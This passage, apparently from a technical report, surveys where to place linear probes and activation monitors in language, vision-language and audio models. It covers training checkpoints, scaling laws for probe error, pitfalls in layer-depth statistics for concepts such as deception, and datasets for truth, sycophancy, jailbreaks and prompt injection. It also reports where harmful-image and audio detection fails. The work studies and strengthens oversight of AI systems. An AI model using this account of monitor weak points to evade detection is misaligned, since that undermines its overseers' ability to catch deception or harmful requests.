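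The overall geometry of the activations also changes, and it does so throughout the network. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective number of directions that a layer's activations occupy:

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

RankMe is the exponential of the entropy S₁ that Skean and colleagues used, but here pᵢ is the share of variance along direction i across the last tokens of many texts. If four directions each hold a quarter of the variance, RankMe is 4.

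In both OLMo-2 and Pythia, RankMe collapsed at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, then shrank again as variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The intermediate layers went through the same three phases as the last layer, so these changes give no reason to move the search for a concept to earlier or later layers.

The shrinking phase doesn't imply a loss of information. In OLMo-2 7B, most of what the model needed to answer a set of science questions was in the lower-variance directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that removing the ten directions with the most variance lowered accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.6%, while keeping only those ten lowered it to 15.5%. RankMe can also fall while intrinsic dimension rises, because RankMe measures how many linear directions the representations use, and intrinsic dimension is the dimension of the curved surface they lie on.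 Lee and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a text lowered intrinsic dimension but raised a linear measure.

A probe can lose accuracy as the geometry changes, even if its layer remains a good choice. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. A probe trained on the starting model fell from 86.4% to 71.4% accuracy on later checkpoints, while new probes trained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. This training came after pretraining, but comparing old and new probes makes sense whenever a model's weights change.

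### Readable but not in the answer

Ravulapalli and Chadha's main experiments use facts given in the prompt. The model reads a list of six items, each paired with a one-word task, followed by some distracting text, and then completes a sentence by naming one item's task. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of a probe at one fixed layer rose from 26% to 97% over pretraining, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61%. At the last checkpoint, the probe was right on 95% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 17% for guessing among the six tasks. In Pythia-410M, probe accuracy stayed close to guessing throughout pretraining, so extra training doesn't always make information readable in a small model.

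The choice of layer mattered more as training went on. In a separate set of experiments on Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy gap between the best layer and the last widened at each of seven checkpoints and ended at 32 percentage points. Someone who kept using the last layer because it did about as well as the others on an early checkpoint would have lost a lot of accuracy by the end.

A model's last layers can preserve information about the right answer even when the model answers wrongly. Ravulapalli and Chadha give the example of a model that always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is right and −2 when it is wrong. The model always answers A, but its scores identify the right answer perfectly. To test whether the scores lose information about the right answer, they trained one classifier on the final residual stream and another on the model's scores for the possible answers.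 On the late checkpoint's errors, the residual stream classifier did no better than the other. Both did poorly there, at 14% and 18% accuracy, so the test could have missed a modest loss of information.

They also tried to correct the wrong answers by steering. Steering towards the right answer fixed 3% of Pythia-1.4B's errors at step 1,000 and 80% at step 8,000. When the probe had to choose the answer to steer towards, steering fixed 19% of errors at step 8,000 and 64% by the end of training. The two methods differ only when the probe picks the wrong answer, so the probe was the main limitation at step 8,000. The steering layers differed between checkpoints, so it is hard to say how much of the early improvement came from training alone.

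### More varied data

Later checkpoints have processed more tokens and usually a wider variety of text. Separating the effects of the two requires models trained on different data, and the clearest such experiments are on image classifiers.

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that these networks often split into two parts. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, add little accuracy and compress the activations until they occupy about as many directions as there are classes. The split appeared early in training and then stayed at roughly the same layer.

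The start of the tunnel is defined as the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. The table gives that layer, with its relative depth in brackets, for two standard architectures.

| Training images | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: 10 classes | 7 (0.37) | 20 (0.59) |
| CINIC-10: 10 classes, several times as many images | 7 (0.37) | 17 (0.50) |
| CIFAR-100: 100 classes | 8 (0.42) | 29 (0.85) |

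Adding more classes moved the start of the tunnel later, by nine layers in ResNet-34, but adding more images of the same ten classes did not. The nine-layer shift depends on defining the start as the layer where accuracy reaches 95% of its final value. With a 98% threshold, the tunnel in ResNet-34 starts at layer 29 with 10 classes and at layer 30 with 100. Accuracy with 10 classes must be almost flat between layers 20 and 29, so a small change in the threshold moves the start of the tunnel by a quarter of the network.

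The tunnel matters most for unfamiliar data. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. Probes on the last layer before the tunnel were usually the most accurate, and accuracy dropped in the tunnel layers, even though those layers had not appeared to reduce accuracy on the original classes.

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the tunnel effect is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They measured the tunnel directly from performance on unfamiliar data, dividing the accuracy at the second-to-last layer by the accuracy at the best layer. The tunnel was strong in 39 networks and weak or negligible in 12.

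Adding classes weakened the tunnel more than adding images per class. Going from 10 classes to 100 weakened it greatly, even though the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Going from 100 to 700 images per class, with 100 classes, had a relatively small effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which adds variety without new photographs, also helped: the second-to-last layer retained 78% of the best layer's accuracy, up from 64%. Higher image resolution helped as well. In one 17-layer network, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall at layer 9 after training on 32-by-32-pixel images, and at layer 13 after training on the same images at 224 by 224.

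In the low-resolution version of that network, the 95% rule would have put the start of the tunnel at layer 14, five layers after performance on unfamiliar data had begun to fall. The point where that performance begins to fall is the relevant measure for a monitor that has to work on unfamiliar inputs.

Harun and colleagues propose that the extractor's length is proportional to the diversity of the training data, and that the tunnel disappears if the data is diverse enough. Their experiments support the direction of the effect, though not strict proportionality. Among eight widely used networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, most had no tunnel and two had a weak one. But most of the unfamiliar test sets contained clear photographs of other objects. The late layers of such networks can still do badly on more unusual inputs, as the previous section's results on blurred and noisy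 images show.

These layer numbers are not a reliable guide to language models, which train on far more varied data and don't learn a fixed list of classes. Comparing the two sets of Pythia models, one trained on text with near-duplicates and one on text without them, would directly test the effect of data variety in language models. If the image results do apply, the models most at risk are those fine-tuned on narrow data, where a late layer could do well on familiar examples and fail on others.

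A small experiment by Reblitz-Richardson suggests that training on narrow text can weaken a representation without affecting probe accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B on three collections of text: fables and fairy tales, writing by Darwin, and sentences made from templates, such as "Stealing is wrong". The best probe accuracy on morally loaded words was 74 or 75% for all three. After correction for activation size, the critical noise was 1.75 for the fables, 1.87 for Darwin and 1.37 for the templates. The 95% interval for the gap between fables and templates barely excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91), and each collection had only one fine-tuning run.

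## What a larger model changes

A good layer found in a small model can guide the choice of layer in a larger one only if the layer where a concept is easiest to read stays at the same relative depth as models grow. The most direct evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who probed every layer of seven models from one family, though only for truth. They also measured how much easier concepts are to read in larger models, and that result is better supported than any finding about depth.

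### Larger models are easier to probe

The study uses six datasets of matched pairs, each with up to a million labelled examples.

| Dataset | What both texts in a pair share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A statement about a person or thing | The answer, swapped for one that is true of something else |
| Sycophancy | A user's claim, with which the assistant agrees | Whether the claim is true |
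| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause to check it against |
| General harm | Most of the wording of a request | The few words that make it harmful |
| Jailbreak | Text that pushes the model to comply, then a refusal | The request inside |
| Prompt injection | An email, web page or tool output, then a refusal | The request hidden inside |

In one harm pair, a question about printing passable twenty-pound notes at home becomes a question about printing stage money.

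Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models, which have had pretraining but no training as assistants. With a million labels, the error of a probe that reads all layers at once followed

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For truth on Qwen2.5, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the parameters multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, so halving the error takes about 23 times as many parameters. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

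The error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, but at very different rates. The smallest α was 0.04 and the largest 0.63, so doubling the parameters removed between 3% and 35% of the error. The exact shape of the law is less certain than the direction. For example, OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and because a line fits any two points, they can't be used to test the shape.

Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is roughly

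E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

where B is 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. With no labels, this gives 0.5, which is guessing. With 1,000 labels, it gives 0.32 for the 7B model and 0.18 for the 72B model. The formula typically misses the measurements by about 0.03, which is accurate enough to show a practical problem: a layer sweep on a small model with few labels may compare probes that are all close to guessing.

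The improvement seems to come more from parameters than from layers. Three pairs of models in the study have the same number of layers but different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers each. Averaged over the six tasks, the larger model in a pair had about 30% less error, as the size law predicts from the parameter counts alone.

### The best layer for truth

For the layer sweep, Wu and Wei trained a linear probe on the last token at every layer, with 100,000 labels.

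| Qwen2.5 model | Best layer | Relative depth | Error at last layer minus error at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 0.67 | 0.084 |
| 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 19 of 28 | 0.68 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 31 of 48 | 0.65 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 45 of 64 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 64 of 80 | 0.80 | 0.018 |

At the first layer, the error was between 0.40 and 0.48 in every model, as expected when single words aren't enough to determine the answer. The error rose again after the layer where it was lowest, at every model size.

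The number of parameters grows almost 150-fold down the table, while the relative depth of the best layer stays between 0.64 and 0.80. The best layer shows no sign of moving towards the input, as it would if Cheng and Antonello's claim about larger models applied to truth. If anything, it moves later. The rank correlation between size and relative depth is 0.57, but with only seven models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. Without the 72B model, the correlation is 0.31.

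The cleanest comparison is between the 1.5B and 7B models, because they have the same number of layers. The best layer was 18 in the 1.5B model and 19 in the 7B model, which has about five times as many parameters. This difference could easily arise from neighbouring layers scoring almost the same.

The choice of layer still matters in large models, because using the last layer adds roughly the same proportion of errors at 72B as at 0.5B. The absolute penalty, given in the last column, shrinks by a factor of 4.7, but the error itself also shrinks. For this type of probe and number of labels, α is 0.27, which implies that the error falls by a factor of about 3.9 between the smallest and largest models.

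This is good evidence for starting a search for the concept of truth 60 to 80% of the way through the layers in a model of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about where to search for harmful requests or jailbreaks, because the sweep covers one concept in one family of base models.

### Later training lowers the error too

Models of different sizes often differ in their training too, so it helps to know how much difference training makes at a fixed size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 for truth at several checkpoints, with a million labels.

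| Stage of training | 7B error | 32B error |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint (step 10,000 for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first stage of pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

By the end of pretraining, the 7B model was almost as easy to probe as the 32B model was after its first pretraining stage. A smaller model that has completed more of its training can therefore be almost as easy to probe as a much larger one.

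Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, helped most when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labels, the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16. With a million labels, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, produced the whole gain. Assistant versions of Qwen2.5 had lower error than their base models at all seven sizes. Post-training may not always help, since two newer assistants, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, had slightly higher error than the size law predicts for a base model of that size.

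The post-training results, like the checkpoint results, aren't reported by layer, so they can't show whether post-training changes the best layer to search for the concept of truth. This matters because most deployed monitors read the activations of post-trained models.

Mixture-of-experts models have both a total and an active parameter count, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. The size law predicts an error of 0.028 from the total count and 0.089 from the active count, and the measured error was 0.044. For a second mixture-of-experts model, from the Gemma-4 family, the error also fell between the two predictions and closer to the one from the total count.

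### How a counting rule makes a trend

Some studies seem to show that concepts move to different layers as models grow. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) shows how such a trend can come from the way researchers reduce a curve to a single number.

Henry studied 17 concepts, including deception, sarcasm and urgency, with about 250 pairs of passages for each. At every layer l, the separation of a concept is

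S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √((tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋) / 2)

The numerator is the distance between the two classes' average activations, and the denominator measures how widely the activations spread within each class. (Σ is a class's covariance matrix, and tr Σ is its total variance.) The curve of S often has several peaks. The method cuts it at the valleys, so that every layer belongs to one segment, and records the first layer after each segment as the place where the concept has settled. For the final segment, which has no layer after it, the method records the model's last layer. A concept had 2.2 segments on average, so someone has to choose which one to use.

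In an invented ten-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 9, separation peaks at layers 2 and 6, with a valley at layer 4. The first segment settles at layer 5, a relative depth of 0.5, and the final segment settles at layer 9, a relative depth of 0.9. A larger model could have almost the same curve but a shallower valley. The method merges two segments when the depth of the valley between them is less than 3% of the highest peak. If the valley's depth is 4% of the peak in the small model and 2% in the large one, the large model has a single segment, which settles at 0.9. A researcher who always uses the first segment would report that the concept had moved deeper by 40% of the network.

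Here are Henry's average depths for the smallest and largest Pythia models under four rules.

| Segment that counts | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 |
| Average of all segments | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.725 | 0.874 |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 |

Concepts settle earlier in the larger model under two of the rules and later under the other two. The first version of the paper reported that depth increased with size, and Henry has withdrawn that claim.

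The increase in the bottom row arises only because layers are numbered from zero but divided by the total number of layers. The deepest segment always settles at the last layer, which is layer 5 in a six-layer model and layer 35 in a 36-layer one, giving 5/6 = 0.833 and 35/36 = 0.972. The same calculation inflates the increase for the highest-scoring segment. Dividing by the last layer's number instead gives 0.87 and 0.90 for that row, so most of the increase disappears.

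The fall in the top row depends on the smallest model. From smallest to largest, the eight Pythia models have depths of 0.627, 0.392, 0.424, 0.588, 0.559, 0.467, 0.331 and 0.412. Without the first, the series begins at 0.392 and ends at 0.412. The smallest model may stand out because its six layers leave little room for separate peaks, and a concept with only one segment settles at the last layer under every rule.

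Average depth can mislead even without a comparison of model sizes, as the results for deception show. Across 23 models, the highest-scoring segment for deception settled at a mean relative depth of 0.782 and a median of 0.958, which is 23/24, the position of the last layer in a 24-layer model. In at least half of the models, deception therefore settled at or very near the last layer, where the method places the end of the final segment by default. Given the mean, the other eleven models must average about 0.58. Setting a deception monitor at 0.78 because of this mean would be a mistake, since deception may have settled near that depth in only a few models.

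The pairs are another reason for doubt. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the pairs' deception ratings as valid, because many supposedly neutral passages expressed the opposite of deception. The depths therefore reflect the contrast between deception and its opposite rather than the presence of deception.

There is also little reason to think the settling point is a special place to read a concept. Henry deleted the concept's direction there and measured how much separation remained at the last layer. This worked better than deletion at the peaks in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. But compared with deletion at other layers of similar depth, it did better in only 263 combinations, or 53%, which is no better than chance. The choice of layer was also unstable, since two halves of the same data led to the same layer only 55% of the time in a test on eight models.

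The direction of a concept changes a great deal between layers. The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a segment averaged 0.285. Noise probably explains only a small part of this change, because directions from two halves of the data at a single layer had a cosine of about 0.97, although that check used the peak layers, where the estimates are least noisy. In the numerical example from the section on probes, a cosine of 0.285 would raise the error rate from 2.3% to about 28%. A monitor moved to a different layer therefore needs a new probe trained there, even within the same model.

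The counting rule can also determine whether models appear to share an order of concepts, even when the activations are the same. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) ranked seven concepts from shallow to deep in 29 models and compared each ranking with the average one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median τ was 0.05 when depth came from the highest-scoring segment and 0.43 when it came from the segment with the tallest peak. The two rules can choose different peaks on the same curve because the score also rewards wide segments.

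### Why relative depth might carry over

If larger models used their extra layers for new kinds of computation, there would be little reason to expect a concept to keep its relative depth. Csordás and colleagues tested this with their linear maps between the layers of two Qwen2.5 models. They scored each map by its relative error,

‖h_large − f(h_small)‖ / ‖h_large‖

where f is the trained map. Layers that did something entirely new in the larger model should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Because the maps instead worked best at matching relative depths, they conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

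The conclusion is plausible for the network as a whole, but it may not hold for an individual concept. The directions with the largest activations dominate this error, and a concept such as deception may account for a tiny part of the activations, so it could move several layers without visibly changing which layers match best.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared more model sizes in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* One of their measures finds where layers switch from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to strengthening it. Another uses the logit lens to find where the KL divergence between a layer's predictions and the final ones falls below half its maximum. The table gives the relative depth of both points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

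| Qwen2.5 assistant model | Layers | Erasing turns to strengthening | Logit lens gap falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The switch from erasing to strengthening stays at nearly the same relative depth in larger models, while the point identified by the lens measure tends to come later. Most of that shift occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers, so extra layers can't be its cause. The shift could reflect a real difference in when the models form their answers, or a difference between their unembeddings.

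The lens measure can also be erratic. For a 1.5B model trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, it gave a relative depth of 0.07 on GSM8K and 0.89 on harder competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. The same relative depth is a good first guess for a larger model in the same family, but a new sweep is needed to confirm it.

### Harder inputs and repeated layers

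Monitoring a fixed layer also works better if the model takes about the same number of layers to represent a concept in easy and hard inputs. Otherwise, a layer chosen using simple lies might come too early to detect complicated ones.

Csordás and colleagues looked for such a delay with a depth score,

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is how much skipping layer l affects the processing of later tokens. If three layers have effects of 1, 1 and 2, the score is (1 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 2.25. A model that relied more on its late layers for hard problems would have a higher score on them. The score did not rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine, though each level had only 20 examples.

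Hu and colleagues likewise found that the depth at which erasing turns to strengthening doesn't increase steadily with task difficulty. In the 7B assistant model, it was 0.64 on everyday language questions, 0.75 on grade-school maths and 0.68 on competition maths. Models trained to reason at length didn't use more of their layers either. They seem to gain from writing out more steps, each of which passes through the whole network again.

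Csordás and colleagues found contrary evidence in small models they trained from scratch on maths. They replaced a token's residual stream with an uninformative average at one layer after another, to find how deep in the model that token was still needed. Later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers, especially when training covered only the answers and not the wording of the questions. They examined just four problems this way, but the result suggests that constant depth comes from how people train language models rather than from a limit of the architecture. A model trained differently could need a deeper reading layer for harder inputs.

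The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a looped model. Looped models apply the same layers several times in a row, so a layer number doesn't identify a single point in the computation. Suppose a model runs a block of four layers six times, for 24 steps. Layer 3 is at a relative depth of 3/24 (0.13) on the first pass and 23/24 (0.96) on the last. Its weights are the same on both passes, but on the last pass its input has already gone through the block five times. A concept that takes many steps to work out could be unreadable at layer 3 on the first pass and easy to read there on a later one. A sweep of a looped model therefore needs a separate probe for each combination of layer and pass.

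### Do concepts stay legible?

Larger models may eventually stop using concepts that people can recognise, in which case no choice of layer would help. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a conjecture of this kind in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Olah, an interpretability researcher, expected very simple models to be easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones to be harder, because these lack the capacity to form clean concepts. He expected models' concepts to become clearer and more like ours as the models approach human ability, but thought that models beyond that point might rely on concepts that people don't have.

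The falling probe errors in Wu and Wei's study fit the part of this curve where concepts become clearer, but they could also fall because larger models know more. A model that has never learned where Bruce Darnell served can't represent the statement about him as false, even if it has a clear concept of truth. The sycophancy data partly controls for this, because it includes only facts that a 0.5B model had already judged correctly, and the error still fell with size. Some of those judgments must have been lucky guesses, but knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation.

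Probes can't test the last part of the conjecture. They need labels from people, so they measure only how clearly a model represents concepts people already have. A model could represent truth more and more clearly while basing its decisions on a concept nobody has named.

Tests on image models are less encouraging. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel showed people images that strongly or weakly activated a single unit of a network, then asked them to predict which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models and more than 130,000 responses, neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated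 the test and applied it to 835 vision models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units, and interpretability also varied with a layer's position in the network.

These findings are consistent with the results for probes. A probe combines thousands of units, each of which is one number in a layer's activations, so a concept can become easier for a probe to read even as the individual units become harder for a person to interpret.

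## Searching models that take images and sound

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image model to a language model. Both parts have layers, so "layer 16" can refer to a layer in either one, and a concept that is hard to read in one part may be easy to read in the other.

### Two stacks and a connector

The image part, or encoder, cuts a picture into square patches and computes a vector for each. A picture 336 pixels wide and high, with 14-pixel patches, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The connector, typically a small neural network, converts each vector vᵢ to the length that the language model uses:

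pᵢ = connector(vᵢ)

The language model then processes a single sequence,

p₁, …, p₅₇₆, e₁, …, eₙ

in which the e's are ordinary text embeddings. The converted patches, or image tokens, have a residual stream just as words do. Audio-language models have a sound encoder in place of the image encoder.

Some models integrate their encoder and language model more closely than others. LLaVA-1.5 keeps a pretrained encoder frozen, while Qwen2.5-VL trains its encoder and connector together with the language model, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki explain in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

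Image tokens usually come before the question and can't draw on it, so they are the same whatever the user asks, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues point out in *Encoded but Unused* (2026). Suppose the picture shows a gun and the user asks how to swap the parts of "this item". The encoder and the image tokens have no access to the request, so they can't represent it as risky. The earliest position where a search could detect the risk is a text token after the picture.

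The encoder's representations depend on its training. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) tests whether object categories carry over between photographs and pictures of written words. In CLIP, which learned to match pictures to captions, recognition of photographs emerged at an earlier layer than recognition of written words. Transfer between the two emerged only in the deepest layers. In DINO and MAE, which learned from pictures alone, transfer stayed near the baseline. But Perception Encoder's results on position showed that the deepest layers aren't best for everything.

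### The same image tokens through two lenses

The logit lens also returns words for image tokens. But a vision-language model's training loss depends only on the text it produces, so nothing directly pushes the image tokens towards the unembedding's word vectors.

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, compared image tokens with words in context instead. They ran about three million picture captions through the language model and stored each word's vector at eight layers. For an image token from any layer, LatentLens finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and returns their words and the captions they came from. For example, a patch of a clock tower might match "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

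One study tested nine models, made by pairing each of three language models with each of three encoders and training only the connector between them. It used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the top five words matched the image patch or, failing that, the whole image. GPT-5's judgments agreed reasonably well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement).

With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of image tokens were interpretable in every model's lower layers. The share rose to 60 to 80% at layers 24 and 30 of 32 in the models based on the language model OLMo, but stayed low in three other models. With LatentLens, it was 60 to 85% at almost every depth, including the input, in almost every model. The tuned lens was no better than the logit lens.

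In the OLMo models, LatentLens could match image patches to suitable words before the first layer had run, while the logit lens could do so only from about three quarters of the way up. The late depth was a property of the logit lens, and someone using only that method would have mistaken it for a property of the models. For example, when the picture contained the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word.

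LatentLens also had a flaw. In three ready-made models, the share of interpretable tokens dropped sharply at some layers. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced these drops to a few stored vectors that were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the image tokens for a cat and a dog are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the stored vectors are (1, 1) for "cat", (1, −1) for "dog" and (5, 0) for "the". The cat's image token has a cosine of 0.995 with "the" and only 0.77 with "cat", so it is matched to "the", as is the dog's. Subtracting the average image token from the image tokens, and the average stored vector from the stored vectors, changes the cat's image token to (0, 1). Its cosine is then 0.6 with "cat" and 0 with "the". The actual correction also divides each dimension by its spread. With that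 correction, 50 to 80% of the image tokens in those three models were interpretable at all layers.

LatentLens can also show which layer's text representations an image token most resembles. Image tokens entering the language model were usually closest to text from the middle layers, around layer 8 or 16, and they changed little in later layers. The exact layers are uncertain because Krojer and colleagues stored no text representations from between layers 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24. Still, this is a good reason not to assume that a layer number means the same thing for images and text, because at layer 1 an image has already been through the whole encoder, while the model has barely begun to combine the words of a sentence.

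Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses what a token represents, and a good match doesn't show that it does. The judge also accepted words for things elsewhere in the picture, so the percentages don't measure how precisely a token represents its own patch.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki found that the logit lens gave poor maps of where objects were in Qwen2.5-VL. They suggest that information leaks from the image tokens into the text tokens as the two mix. However, copying information to a later token doesn't delete the original. It seems at least as likely that the information was still there in a form that the unembedding doesn't read. Their remedy was to fine-tune the model with an extra loss,

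−log p("cat" | last-layer image token)

for patches that show a cat, and the reverse for patches that don't. The maps became much sharper. A lens curve can therefore change because of fine-tuning that was never meant to teach the model a new concept.

### Evidence that the answer ignores

Veikherman and colleagues asked why vision-language models get simple questions wrong, such as what colour a traffic light is. Either the image tokens don't contain the answer, or the model fails to use it.

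Their probe uses the logit lens to rank the vocabulary at each image token inside the object's outline, then computes the share of competing words ranked below the correct one. If the light is red and "red" ranks above nine of the ten other colours, the score is 0.9. Averaging over the object's tokens gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression combines the layer scores. A second probe checks that the model represents the object itself. Together, the two probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

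The probes found the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which the evidence is really there. If the probes find nothing in at least a fraction q of the cases without evidence, they find nothing in at least q(1 − m) of all errors, so

m ≥ 1 − P(probes find nothing) / q

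They estimated q by adding noise to the object and rerunning the probes. For example, if the probes found nothing in 20% of the original errors and 80% of the noisy versions, m would be at least 75%. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

These bounds may be too high, because noise hides the whole object and not only its colour. In a picture where only the colour is missing from the activations, a probe could still guess "red" because it detects a fire engine. It would then find a colour more often than it does on noisy pictures, so the true q would be smaller than the estimate. The task is also easier for the probes than for the model, because the researchers tell the probes where the object is.

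An experiment supports the main conclusion. The researchers made every text token attend more strongly to the object at all layers. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they hadn't, but it also made about 5% of the correct answers wrong. We would expect the first rate to be higher than the second if the probes are often right, though most errors remained.

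No single layer was best. In Qwen, material was readable early, while the scores for colour and object identity rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence of the object increased more gradually. But every layer's score is computed through the unembedding, so some of the late rises could be like those that disappeared under LatentLens. An ordinary linear probe on the activations could be used to check the late rises, since it detected colour and material almost as well as the rank-based probe.

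### Where harmful content becomes readable

Models often respond safely to a harmful request in text but not when the harmful part is in a picture. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful part was in text and 53.3% when it was in a picture. In 37% of the 200 failures they read, the model seemed to have missed the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous object but not to the risk. A probe for "there is a gun in the picture" could therefore work well even when the model has no usable representation of "this request is dangerous".

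Studies disagree about the depth at which harm becomes readable. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that classifiers could separate safe from unsafe inputs with over 90% accuracy by layer 4, compared with about layer 10 in text-only models. It attributes the difference to visual information, which it says lets the concept of safety emerge earlier. A simpler explanation is that the encoder has already extracted much of the information that separates the inputs, as the results on image tokens suggest. The safe and unsafe pictures may also differ in style, which a classifier could detect at any depth.

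*Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead points to the middle layers. In a two-dimensional plot of the last token's activations in MiniGPT-v2, harmful and harmless inputs were most clearly separated around layer 15, about halfway up, and mixed again in later layers. But a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that a probe would find in thousands of dimensions. The paper's own method detects harmful inputs with a linear probe on the final layer, so the information must still be present there.

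*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe at every layer of the language model in six audio-language models. The harmful examples were recordings that had got the model to give an unsafe answer. The probes detected risk better in the middle and late layers, while the probability of words that begin a refusal, measured with the logit lens, stayed near zero. That probability was low partly because the team had selected recordings that the model didn't refuse. The probes may also have partly detected acoustic differences, because some of the harmful recordings contained several speakers or added distortion, while the harmless ones used for training were synthetic speech.

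Test recordings should include risks that a transcript would miss. According to *VoxSafeBench* (2026), speech models refuse spoken harmful requests about as often as written ones, but they do much worse when the risk comes from who is speaking or what is happening in the background. A monitor validated only on text read aloud could fail in these cases.

### Do pictures and words meet in the middle?

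If a model represents a picture and its description in the same way at some layer, a probe trained on text at that layer might also work on pictures. This would save a lot of labelling, since harmful text is much easier to collect than harmful pictures.

The idea that such layers exist is called the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory about the human brain. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps different kinds of input into a shared space in its middle layers, works on them there, and converts the result into the output format at the end. Their test is whether a picture is closer to its own caption than to other captions:

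average cos(pictureᵢ, captionᵢ) − average cos(pictureᵢ, captionⱼ), with j ≠ i

This difference was positive in the intermediate layers of two vision-language models, LLaVA and Chameleon, on a thousand pictures. It was also positive for sounds and their labels in the audio model SALMONN.

They also tested whether the models use the shared space. They showed Chameleon a picture containing two colours and, from a chosen layer onwards, replaced the image tokens for one colour with a vector built from the words for the new and old colours. They counted a success only if the model's answer changed for that colour and not for the other, which rules out the vector simply making the model more likely to output the new word. The intervention worked reliably, so the later layers can process a word vector as if it were part of a picture. However, colour is an easy case, and harm depends on far more context.

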